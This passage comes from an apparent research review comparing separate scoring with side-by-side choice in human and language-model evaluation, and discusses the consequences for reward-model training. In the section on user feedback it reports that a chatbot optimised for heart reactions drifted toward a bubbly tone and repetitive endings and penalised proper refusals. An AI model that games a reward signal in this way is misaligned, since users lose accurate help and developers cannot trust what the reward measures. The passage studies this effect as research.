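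| Writers (first against second) | Expected winner | Estimated chance that the first is better | First's average score minus second's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 against human | Human | 42% | −0.82 |
| Second smallest against smallest | Second smallest | 69% | +0.64 |
| Second largest against second smallest | Second largest | 63% | +0.32 |
| Largest against second largest | Largest | 58% | +0.24 |
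| Human against largest GPT-3 | Neither | 54% | −0.39 |

The estimates matched all five expectations and the scores only two, but the methods disagreed less than those counts suggest. Both put the four GPT-3 models in the same order. Scores failed on two of those comparisons because the gaps, though in the expected direction, were not statistically reliable. Only the human and the largest GPT-3 changed places, and the evidence for that is weak, since the estimate was not reliably different from 50 per cent and the score gap passed only a lenient test.

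The workers had the same stories available whichever way they answered, so the experiment is better evidence about response scale than about evaluation mode. Its results suggest that scores can obscure a ranking even when people have read the competing texts. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't regard side-by-side choices between single texts as the solution, because a model could win more than half its comparisons and still be the worse one to use if its occasional failures are disastrous.

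### Answers from people with no settled view

Many annotators may have no underlying preference that either format could measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the data behind reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes answers from people who have no such preference. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from research on political opinion, which found that people asked the same question months apart often gave unrelated answers.

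PRISM is one of two datasets examined in which people gave scores on long numerical scales. It contains people's ratings of models' replies, including 683 pairs in which one person rated nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of these pairs, or 20 per cent. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

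The researchers then classified 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, all involving identical text. In 25, they judged that the text gave no basis for a real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought people had formed a view on the spot and might reasonably have formed a different one. For example, one person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps finding it balanced one day and evasive the other.

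In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The overall rate of inconsistency was 36 per cent, but that figure includes pairs of prompts that differed in harm. Among the pairs the researchers considered equivalent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent.

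This is strong evidence that scores contain noise that isn't caused by a change of format. But most repeated judgments in both datasets were fairly consistent, so "often" needs qualification. The evidence also covers only scores, so it doesn't show whether choices would have been steadier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument therefore applies best to close pairs, where the reversals in the study of Alpaca's answers were concentrated.

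They also found that annotators who contradicted themselves more gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and that removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The scale's limits could explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if less consistent annotators do tend to give lower ratings, collecting more scores will not simply cancel out the noise.

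Reversals should go in no particular direction if people have no view, but they should follow a pattern if people form a view on the spot from whatever the screen makes noticeable, because a second answer makes some qualities more noticeable than others. This distinction matters for evaluability, which is a theory about what that pattern should be.

### The mark that evaluability would leave

The evaluability hypothesis predicts that when scores and choices disagree, choices will tend to favour the answer that is better on a hard-to-judge quality such as coverage. To test this on text, researchers would need to pick the quality and label which answer in each pair is better on it before collecting any judgments.

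This can't be determined from the published human data, because the table sorts the reversals only by the arbitrary numbering of the responses. But the researchers released their data, and about 71 strict reversals would be enough for a rough test. If the direction were random, a split of about 44 to 27 or wider would occur only about one time in twenty. The test could miss a weaker lean.

Reversals that mostly go in one direction would not be conclusive either, because noise can produce that pattern if one format is noisier than the other. Suppose the fuller answer is better in every pair, and that scores favour it 70 per cent of the time and choices 90 per cent. Only the choice favours it in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 per cent of pairs, and only the scores favour it in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 per cent. In most reversals the choice favours the fuller answer, but only because scores are noisier in general.

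Researchers could guard against this by including equal numbers of pairs in which the tidier answer is better overall and pairs in which the fuller answer is. If the accuracies stay the same, noise then produces 17 per cent of reversals in each direction, and it would not explain any remaining imbalance. Researchers could also follow Hsee's method with the CD changers by telling some annotators what a complete answer should cover. If evaluability causes the reversals, this information should raise the scores of fuller answers and have much less effect on choices.

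### Recent studies that come close

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that changes only the evaluation mode while people judge answers from recent chat models. Several studies come close, but some use labels that can obscure the mode. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators gave "pointwise" scores to 100 responses, but they saw the responses in pairs. A separate study of 30 pairs collected preferences, with one annotator for each pair. The two sets of results differ in the texts and the number of judges as well as the response scale.

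In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), annotators saw two responses together and scored each from 1 to 5. Their instructions said that the second response was there only to keep their scale calibrated, and that they should expect equal scores and not force a winner. This resembles the joint condition in the study of stories, so even a 2026 paper that reports "scores" may have collected them jointly.

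*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both scores and comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people scored each of 15 responses, for 18,750 scores in total. With 25 scores per response, the data could provide the baseline that the study of Alpaca's answers lacks. An analyst could split the 25 people into two groups at random, rank the responses by each group's scores, and see how often the rankings disagree. Scores and comparisons would have to disagree more often than that to show an effect of format.

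Comparisons can also be noisier than separate ratings. After a pilot, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had people mark each reply as reasonable or unreasonable. It concluded that if people see reasonableness as a yes-or-no matter, making them compare two replies adds noise and lowers agreement. This fits the earlier point that attributes with only two values are often easy to judge alone. When both replies are reasonable, people forced to choose must pick one without perceiving a difference.

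The closest designs come from machine translation. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared three ways for people to evaluate translations: marking the errors in one translation, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and ranking two translations side by side. The first two differ only in whether people judge translations separately or together, and the last two differ only in whether people mark errors or give a ranking.

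In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), professional translators rated the output of ten translation systems with one, two, three or four translations on the screen. The researchers ran every evaluation twice with different annotators, which measures how much people disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues also compared scores for outputs shown alone with scores for outputs shown side by side. They measured how closely annotators agreed within each format but did not report how often two identical rounds of scoring would rank a pair of outputs differently.

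Results from translation may not carry over to chatbots, however. A translator scoring a translation can check its accuracy against the original sentence without seeing another version. Someone scoring a chatbot's answer to a medical question usually has no such text to check it against. If the evaluability hypothesis is right, the evaluation mode should matter less for translations than for chat answers, at least when people judge accuracy.

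## Whether language models used as judges show the same pattern

Like an annotator, a language model can score one answer or choose between two, so its scores and choices can disagree in the same ways. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment from GPT-3.5-Turbo on about 42,000 pairs, and they gave 500 pairs to people. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

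| | Choice: equal | Choice: Response 1 | Choice: Response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 27.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 57.4 |
| Scores: Response 1 higher | 9.7 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 21.6 |
| Scores: Response 2 higher | 9.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| Total | 47.1 | 26.5 | 26.4 | |

The two formats agreed on 42.0 per cent of pairs, while 49.1 per cent were tie mismatches and 8.9 per cent were strict reversals. The overall rate of disagreement was almost the same as for the human annotators, but the model produced more ties and fewer reversals.

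GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so its scores often tied. Its scores agreed with its side-by-side choices on 42 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 38 per cent or so expected if the two were unrelated, given how often each produced ties and wins. Both formats produced a winner in 23.2 per cent of pairs, and the winners differed in 38 per cent of those, compared with 34 per cent for people.

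The annotators declared ties themselves, but GPT-3.5 was counted as tying only when its pick changed with the order of the answers. This happened for 47 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random picks. Counting these cases as ties also hides some reversals. If scores favour Response 1 and the model picks whichever answer comes second, asking once could produce a strict reversal, while asking in both orders produces a tie mismatch.

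The prompts differed in other ways too. The scoring prompt told GPT-3.5 to think step by step before giving a number, and its examples were a list of foods for someone with a nut allergy and a definition of a lakehouse. The comparing prompt asked for the "preferred (least wrong)" output and allowed no text except the choice, and its examples were a to-do list and a design document for a game. Reasoning alone can greatly change a model's answers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) asked models the most a household should pay in tax for cleaner water, and two of them more than doubled their figures when allowed to reason before answering. The disagreement in GPT-3.5's judgments therefore mixes the effects of mode, scale, reasoning, examples and order.

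Newer judges still show the pattern. In a smaller check by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4's scores and choices disagreed on 50 per cent of pairs, against 58 per cent for GPT-3.5. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls the problem "score-comparison inconsistency" and treats it as a general fault of judge models. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave both answers to a prompt the same score in 67 per cent of pairs, even on a scale from 0 to 100. A finer scale evidently does little to separate answers if the model uses few of its values.

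### When comparison favours the worse answer

These figures don't show which format was right. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared judge models' verdicts with human ones on two sets of answer pairs. The first set has 1,131 human verdicts from MT-Bench on ordinary answers from various models. The second has 319 pairs from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. Each judge chose between the two answers and, separately, scored each one alone, with the higher-scoring answer counting as its verdict. The table gives the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched the human ones. "Remedy" is a method described below.

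| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: choices | Adversarial: remedy | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: choices | Ordinary: remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Choices did better than scores on ordinary pairs and worse on adversarial ones. The adversarial gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, at six pairs out of 319. The table omits Llama 3.1 because the paper gives two different figures for it.

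GPT-3.5's results are the most informative about reversals. It was right on 167 adversarial pairs when scoring and 115 when choosing, so the two formats gave different verdicts on at least 52. Noise can't explain this, because a judge that chose at random would be right about half the time, and GPT-3.5 chose correctly only 36 per cent of the time. Its scores barely separated the two kinds of answer, while its choices usually favoured the wrong one. LLMBar also labels in advance which answer follows the instruction, unlike the human data on Alpaca's answers, so the direction of these reversals is known.

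Choices do better than scores on ordinary pairs partly because of ties. On MT-Bench the judges gave whole-number scores, which often tie. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the model gave it, so a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 5 made 4.4. When they used the same weighting on a third set of 358 ordinary pairs, choices still did better, but with GPT-4o as judge their lead was under 4 points instead of 17.

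The adversarial pairs were designed to mislead judges, much as Hsee picked programmers and CD changers that were likely to produce a reversal. They show that comparison can mislead a judge model, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

The researchers then asked a judge to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. The paper's example is less clear-cut. The task was to write a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. The human-labelled winner was "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", but the judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", as plenty of editors would.

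The proposed remedy, PrePair, has the model analyse each answer in a separate request. The model is then given both answers with both analyses and chooses between them. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36.1 to 54.2 per cent. A control version that asked for the same two analyses but kept both answers in view while the model wrote them reached only 37.6 per cent. Both versions ended with a choice between two visible answers, so the response scale cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence that having a second answer in view changes how a model judges text, though it applies mainly to weaker judges. For GPT-4o, the control did exactly as well as PrePair. PrePair also lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

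### Which attributes comparison brings out

Sunstein, in *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A*, expects comparison to bring out important characteristics that people would otherwise disregard. Jeong and colleagues describe the opposite effect, imagining an interviewer who compares two candidates and picks the more fluent speaker over the one with stronger technical skills. In Bohnet's hiring experiment, however, employers who compared candidates relied more on past performance.

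Evaluability concerns how easy an attribute is to judge, regardless of its importance, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. One LLMBar prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists applications in medicine, finance and other fields, and the other describes a robotic vacuum cleaner. The human label favours the vacuum cleaner because the prompt asked for a single example. GPT-3.5 chose the list when it compared the answers, citing its breadth, but when it analysed each answer alone, its analysis identified that the list went beyond the instruction.

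A reader can tell from a single answer whether it gives one example or several, but breadth is harder to judge without a narrower answer beside it. By the classification suggested earlier, comparison gave more weight to the attribute that was harder to judge alone, as the hypothesis predicts, and this produced a worse verdict. The peeling pair shows the same pattern, since a livelier answer beat one that seemed to follow the rules better.

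Evaluability doesn't explain every case. Jeong and colleagues also mention a liking for authoritative tones, which a judge can detect in a single answer. If comparison also gives more weight to tone, something other than evaluability must be responsible. One possibility is distinction bias, which makes small differences of degree seem larger side by side. Evaluability also has trouble explaining the 64 explanations, because in those cases the judge had already found the flaw and still gave it too little weight. Sorting the adversarial pairs by whether the wrong answer's appeal is visible when that answer is seen alone would show how many of the reversals evaluability can explain.

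### Knowledge, memory and order

A language model has read about a wide range of salaries, exam results and essays, so if the evaluability hypothesis is right, its scores and choices should disagree less than a novice's. But a model that scores each answer in a fresh request can't learn from the rest of the batch, whereas an annotator can.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, provide the closest thing to a clean test of evaluation mode in current models, although they asked about money instead of text. They had models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). (They make no claim that models feel anything.) Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, did this in three ways: with each sum in its own request, with sums one at a time but their earlier ratings in view, and with all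 the sums in one prompt. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings,

$$r = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where *x* is the sum, *r* the strength of the rating, and β its strength at £1. If the exponent ρ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the rating hardly depends on the sum. The last column of the table follows from the fitted exponents.

| How the model saw the sums | ρ | Rating for £10 as a multiple of the rating for £1 |
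|---|---|---|
| One per request | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| One at a time, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| All together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 |

A second study, about rises and falls in a share price, gave the same ordering. The first row matches the curve that Hsee and colleagues predicted for people who know only the neutral value, here zero, and the last row matches the curve they predicted for people who know the range. The models' wide knowledge did not help them much, presumably because they could not infer from it which sums this experiment would use.

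When models saw all the sums together, they also answered with a numbered list instead of one number, and the list format might itself encourage a model to spread its ratings out. Marks and Vollberg point this out and rely on the condition where earlier ratings were visible, because the answer format stayed the same and the curve still partly straightened. They tested only two models in all three conditions.

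Larger sums still got higher ratings in every condition, so the straightening is not a reversal. The comparison of gains with losses came closer to a reversal. When Kimi K2.5 rated each sum alone, it rated a £1 gain about 3 points more strongly than a £1 loss. When it rated all the sums together, the loss was stronger by 1.4 points. For GPT-5 nano the difference disappeared. Both models could tell sums apart in a separate task, where they chose between a gamble and a sure amount and nearly always took the gamble when it was worth more on average. If a judge's scores hardly varied but its choices discriminated well, its judgments of a set of answers would contain many tie mismatches.

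The order in which options appear is a larger problem for models. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four models compared passages of text for their relevance to a search, and swapping the passages reversed the verdict on between 24 and just over 45 per cent of pairs. The models failed to separate the best passages from unacceptable ones in nearly a third of cases. Their stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong verdicts.

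Flips of this kind may largely reflect how close the two answers are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on the gap in quality, a rival explanation that the human data also left open. The flipped verdicts on near-equal answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* are consistent with it. But closeness doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5 usually chose the better answer when it compared two answers it had scored equally.

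### Repeating a finding or having the bias

The simplest way to look for a joint-separate reversal would be to give a model Hsee's own problems. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) did this with an early version of GPT-3.5, but only for separate evaluation. In a repeat of Hsee's gift study, the model's average generosity ratings were 5.97 for the $45 scarf and 3.99 for the $55 coat. The effect size was 9.25, compared with 0.78 for people in the large international replication.

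Most of that difference arises because the model's ratings varied so little. The gap between its averages was about two points, roughly double the human one, but its ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.2, against 1.14 across thousands of people. The model rated only one gift in each run, so the study has no joint condition, and nobody seems to have published a test that gives a model both the joint and separate versions of one of these problems.

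Even a complete reversal would be hard to interpret, because Hsee's papers and many summaries of them are probably in the training data. A model might give the same answers as people because it weighs options as they do, or because their answers were in its training data. One result from Park and colleagues looks like the second. Shafir reported in 1993 that choosing and rejecting could favour the same option. The international replication did not find this (its effect size was −0.13), but the model showed it far more strongly than Shafir's own participants (2.11 against 0.35). Repeating published results can't be the whole explanation, though, since the model reproduced only three of the eight original findings that the researchers could analyse.

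Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested copying directly with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They showed the models the abstract of one of three papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The papers put the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times that of a gain. The models then decided whether to accept a series of bets. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, although the texts described it as a bias. The prompt told them to use only the information provided, which invites copying. In another study, without that instruction, the researchers told the models that two currencies had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is no evidence that people like Tenits more, since anyone would prefer the larger sum, yet the models went on to favour Tenits.

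Reversals caused by the response scale raise the same doubt. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026) reports 25,920 requests to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often chose the bet more likely to win but put a higher price on the long shot, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had done. Those earlier experiments are famous, and both they and the 2026 study changed the response scale and the evaluation mode together.

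Alexander and Kling took more care to hide their source, a survey about water quality, by withholding the published name of its pollution scale so that models were less likely to recognise it. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended in every trial that a household earning $75,000 vote for a cleaner river at $3,000 a year. When they asked it for the most that a household earning $100,000 should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The model considered one policy at a time in both cases, so the two questions differed in the kind of answer they called for, not in evaluation mode. The gap may only reflect a habit of saying yes, which the researchers plan to check by swapping the order of the options.

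Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, come closer to isolating the effect of evaluation mode, because every answer is in money. If a model estimates that a person would pay $12 for a mug and $8 for a pen, it should also estimate that she would pay $4 to exchange the pen for the mug. They tested for this kind of consistency and concluded that no single set of underlying values can faithfully summarise the models' answers. But asking about an exchange is a different question from asking for a price, so the mismatch need not come from seeing two items at once.

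Some results are hard to explain as models repeating published findings. Eight of the nine chat models that Marks and Vollberg tested rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they saw each sum alone, the opposite of the textbook claim that losses loom larger than gains. A judge model comparing two newly written answers also has no published finding about that pair to repeat. To test for the less-is-better bias itself, researchers could rerun the dinnerware study with an invented product and new prices. They would ask for a price in every condition, show one set per request or both sets in one prompt, and swap the order. A model that offered less for the larger set only when it saw that set alone would be doing more than reciting Hsee's result.

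## What the findings imply for collecting and using feedback

Annotators often choose between two answers, while most users of the finished model read only one. If seeing answers side by side changes what people value, a reward model trained on those choices learns the preferences of people who are comparing answers, which most users don't do.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Under the evaluability hypothesis, people give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone when they compare answers side by side. In the earlier invented example, accuracy counted at 0.9 of its full weight side by side and at 0.3 alone. A reward model trained on those comparisons would treat a point of accuracy as worth 0.9 points of formatting, while a user who sees one answer would react as if it were worth 0.3. The model's weight on accuracy, relative to layout, tone and fluency, would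 be three times too high to match her reaction, but still slightly too low to match how much she cares about accuracy.

Distinction bias would distort the weights differently. Comparing answers would exaggerate differences of degree, such as a fourth example or a slightly wittier phrase, relative to differences of kind, such as whether the answer does the task at all. In the study of poetry sales, students who compared the figures gave more weight to the step from 80 copies to 240, and less to the step from none to 80, than students who saw one figure each. If people judge answers the same way, a reward model trained on comparisons would give too much weight to making good answers excellent and too little to avoiding failures.

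The usual training method could make this worse, because it learns how often an answer wins and nothing about how much the difference matters. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in reward that corresponds to a win rate *P*:

$$g(x,y_a) - g(x,y_b) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer an answer with an extra example, and seven in ten prefer an answer with the right dose of a medicine to one with the wrong dose, because the other three miss the error. The reward gap is then 2.20 for the extra example and 0.85 for the right dose, so a trivial difference that everyone notices counts for more than a dangerous one that some people miss. Developers could correct this by recording and keeping how strongly annotators prefer an answer.

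Collecting scores instead of comparisons would not remove every distortion. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a paper on what people reward in AI responses, summarises evidence that preference models favour longer responses, and that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer responses that agree with them. A reader can detect assertiveness and agreement in a single answer, so the evaluability hypothesis gives no reason to expect scores to be free of these two biases.

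### Training on scores and training on choices

Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when developers train on one format and evaluate with the other. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and they kept the answer that got the highest reward from each reward model. People then judged these answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by scoring each one. A win counted as one point and a tie as half.

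| How people judged | Gain over the base model, trained on scores | Gain over the base model, trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By score | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

When people judged by choice, the base model won 33.9 per cent of the time, outputs selected by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2 per cent, and outputs selected by the reward model trained on choices won 45.1 per cent. When people judged by score, the advantage of training on choices disappeared. The 0.7-point difference in the bottom row is too small to show which reward model is better, because a win rate over 553 instructions has a standard error of up to about 2 points. Even the 5.9-point difference in the top row is only about twice its standard error if we treat the two win rates as independent.

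The amount of data does not obviously explain the result. Nearly half of GPT-3.5's 46,500 comparisons were ties, which the training method can't use. That left about 24,600, the same as the number of scores. The training method doesn't explain the result either. Bansal and colleagues also turned the scores into comparisons and trained both reward models in the same way. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the model trained on scores still won more often when outputs were scored (46 per cent against 42), and the model trained on choices won more often when outputs were compared (47.3 against 45).

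But GPT-3.5 supplied both the training data and the verdicts in that test, so the reward models may have learned GPT-3.5's habits in each format. The effect also shrank to about one point in each direction when the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers instead of picking the best of 64. The result is a good reason to evaluate a model in more than one format, since a developer who used only choices would have reported more than twice the improvement that scores showed. It is weak evidence for evaluability, because one cannot tell from a win rate which qualities improved.

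### Feedback from people who read one answer

People who click a thumbs-up button usually see only one answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a similar signal, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would leave a heart. They then tuned a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, using this reward alongside helpfulness and safety rewards based on annotators' comparisons.

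Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart model's average reward on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised that rate by 9.7 per cent and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent.

However, helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and under strong optimisation it produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalised proper refusals. Han and colleagues warn that the reward model, used alone, would give too much weight to a narrow quality, mainly positive tone.

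Evaluability would predict this, since a reader can recognise a warm tone without seeing another answer. But the study does not isolate the effect of evaluation mode, because the heart model learned from users and the helpfulness model from trained annotators, and a heart expresses affection as well as approval. Hearts were also rare, at about 0.1 per cent of messages, and clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People who wanted help with tax law may have been satisfied without sending one.

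Like a score given to one answer, a heart also can't reveal an error that the reader missed.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate these explanations by having people judge the same answers in all four combinations of mode and scale. For each prompt, they would write four versions of an answer, thorough or thin and tidy or untidy, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The thorough, untidy version and the thin, tidy one form the pair that could produce a reversal. A reversal alone would not show which quality gains or loses influence when people see both answers, so researchers would also use pairs that differ only in thoroughness or only in tidiness.

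Different people would judge in each format. Those who judged answers alone would see only a few, each on a different prompt, so that they couldn't learn the range through practice. These answers would come from all four versions, which would avoid the problem in the study of GPT-2's stories, where workers in the separate condition saw only one kind of story. Half the people in each format would also be told the range, for example that answers to this question usually cover between two and nine of the main points.

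The table gives the predicted winner, assuming that annotators care most about coverage and can recognise it when they compare outputs side by side, and that the researchers chose gaps that allow a reversal.

| Account | Rated alone | Accepted or rejected alone | Rated side by side | Chosen side by side | Effect of stating the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Same in every format | Same | Same | Same | None |
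| Evaluability | Tidy | Tidy | Thorough | Thorough | Thorough also wins alone |
| Prominence | Tidy | No clear prediction | Tidy | Thorough | None |
| Want and should | Tidy | Tidy | Thorough | Thorough | None |

Side-by-side ratings distinguish the evaluability explanation from the prominence explanation, and the range information distinguishes evaluability from the want-and-should explanation. The accept-or-reject format is the least sensitive, because two answers that are both good enough will both pass. It is still worth including because it most resembles a thumbs-up button.

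Distinction bias and evaluability make the same predictions here, so testing for distinction bias requires measuring what happens after the judgment. Researchers could give each reader one answer to use and check how well she completes the task. If thorough answers won the comparisons but helped readers no more than thin ones, the comparisons exaggerated the difference. Another explanation, that the second answer gives readers useful information, also predicts the same winners. The test suggested earlier for the CD changers, telling some people that the second option was made up, would work for this explanation too.

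### Measuring the noise

This design needs repeated judgments. Alexander and Kling distinguish reliability, which is whether repeating a question gives the same answer, from convergent validity, which is whether different ways of measuring the same thing agree. Without a measure of reliability, a failure of convergent validity is hard to interpret.

Suppose two rounds of scores name different winners in a share *d*<sub>s</sub> of pairs, and two rounds of choices do so in a share *d*<sub>c</sub>. If the format makes no difference, errors are independent, and every pair is equally hard, scores and choices should disagree in a share

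$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{(1-2d_s)(1-2d_c)}\right)$$

The study that produced the human data on Alpaca's answers did not measure how often each format disagrees with itself, so the repeat rates here are invented. If two rounds of scores disagreed in 38 per cent of pairs and two rounds of choices in 26 per cent, noise alone would make scores and choices disagree in 33 per cent, which is almost all of the 34 per cent in that data. If each format disagreed with itself in only 10 per cent of pairs, noise would account for 10 points and leave 24 to explain. The formula gives the minimum disagreement from noise, which is higher if some pairs are hard to score and others are hard to compare.

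Developers can measure noise without running the whole experiment by repeating a small subset of items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. They found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in their consistency, so developers probably can't screen for consistency in advance. It is still unknown whether excluding or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

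### Three of the four combinations, in translation

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* comes closest to the proposed experiment. The same three professional translators judged each translation in all three of the study's formats, which the table below compares. The researchers converted the marked errors into scores and measured how well each pair of formats agreed on which translation was better, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

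| Methods compared | What differs | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked alone and errors marked side by side | Mode | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Errors marked side by side and ranking side by side | Scale | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Errors marked alone and ranking side by side | Both | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Changing the mode and changing the scale reduced agreement by about the same amount, and changing both reduced it further. This suggests that both contribute to format disagreement. But the researchers didn't repeat any method in full, so noise could account for much of the gap between 0.63 and 1. They also collected the separate judgments a year before the others.

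The methods agreed much better about whole translation systems. They ranked the two systems in the same order in all five Chinese-to-English system pairs and four of the five English-to-German ones, and the one exception was not statistically significant. Format may therefore matter less to a developer who wants to know which model is better on average than to one who trains a reward model on individual pairs of outputs.

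### Helping annotators judge

If evaluability causes reversals, the obvious remedy is to tell annotators the range of quality. The evidence that this works is strong for CD changers and Jane's exam, but thin for text. The annotators in the study of Alpaca's answers saw a few solved examples before they qualified, yet they scored about 80 per cent of answers above 4. Annotators may learn little about the range in one task from an example of another. They would probably need to see the range for each prompt, perhaps by reading a weak and a strong answer to it first.

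A reference answer would give every annotator the same standard and help them notice omissions in answers they score alone. This is an inference from laboratory findings. Annotators may also penalise a good answer for taking a different approach from the reference. A weak reference would help little, because two answers that both beat it easily might still get the same score.

There is better evidence for scoring two answers side by side. In the translation study, annotators agreed more when they marked errors in two translations side by side, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. When both Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it consistently 67 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent when they saw translations alone. They also found a larger number of serious accuracy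 errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, many of which they had missed earlier.

Unlike a simple choice, joint scoring also records how much better one answer is. However, it would not remove reversals caused by prominence, and it takes more work. The same researchers estimate that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors.

Another remedy is to have people rate each answer alone before they choose. The closest evidence, from a method called PrePair that Jeong and colleagues devised for judge models, is mixed. People may respond differently from models, since someone who has just given one answer a 6 and the other a 5 may feel obliged to choose the 6. Scores and choices would then agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

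Some developers ask for a choice only when scores tie. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) had four AI judges score pairs of answers to 120 health queries, then asked them to choose whenever the totals were equal. GPT-6 Sol tied on 17 queries and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 46. This method handles tie mismatches without a second judgment on every pair, but it misses strict reversals because it never rechecks a pair whose scores differ. The human evaluators always chose between the answers, so, as the paper acknowledges, its comparison of judges and people measures how well scores reproduce human preferences rather than agreement on the same task.

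### Dropping pairs that are too similar

Reversals in the human data were concentrated among answers of similar quality, so developers might be tempted to discard close pairs. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, offer a way to find prompts on which two models are hard to tell apart. They sample several answers from each model and calculate

$$\text{separability} = \max(S_A, S_B) - C$$

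where *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> are the average similarities among each model's own answers, and *C* is the average similarity between one model's answers and the other's. If the models' own answers have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the similarity between models is 0.5, separability is 0.3.

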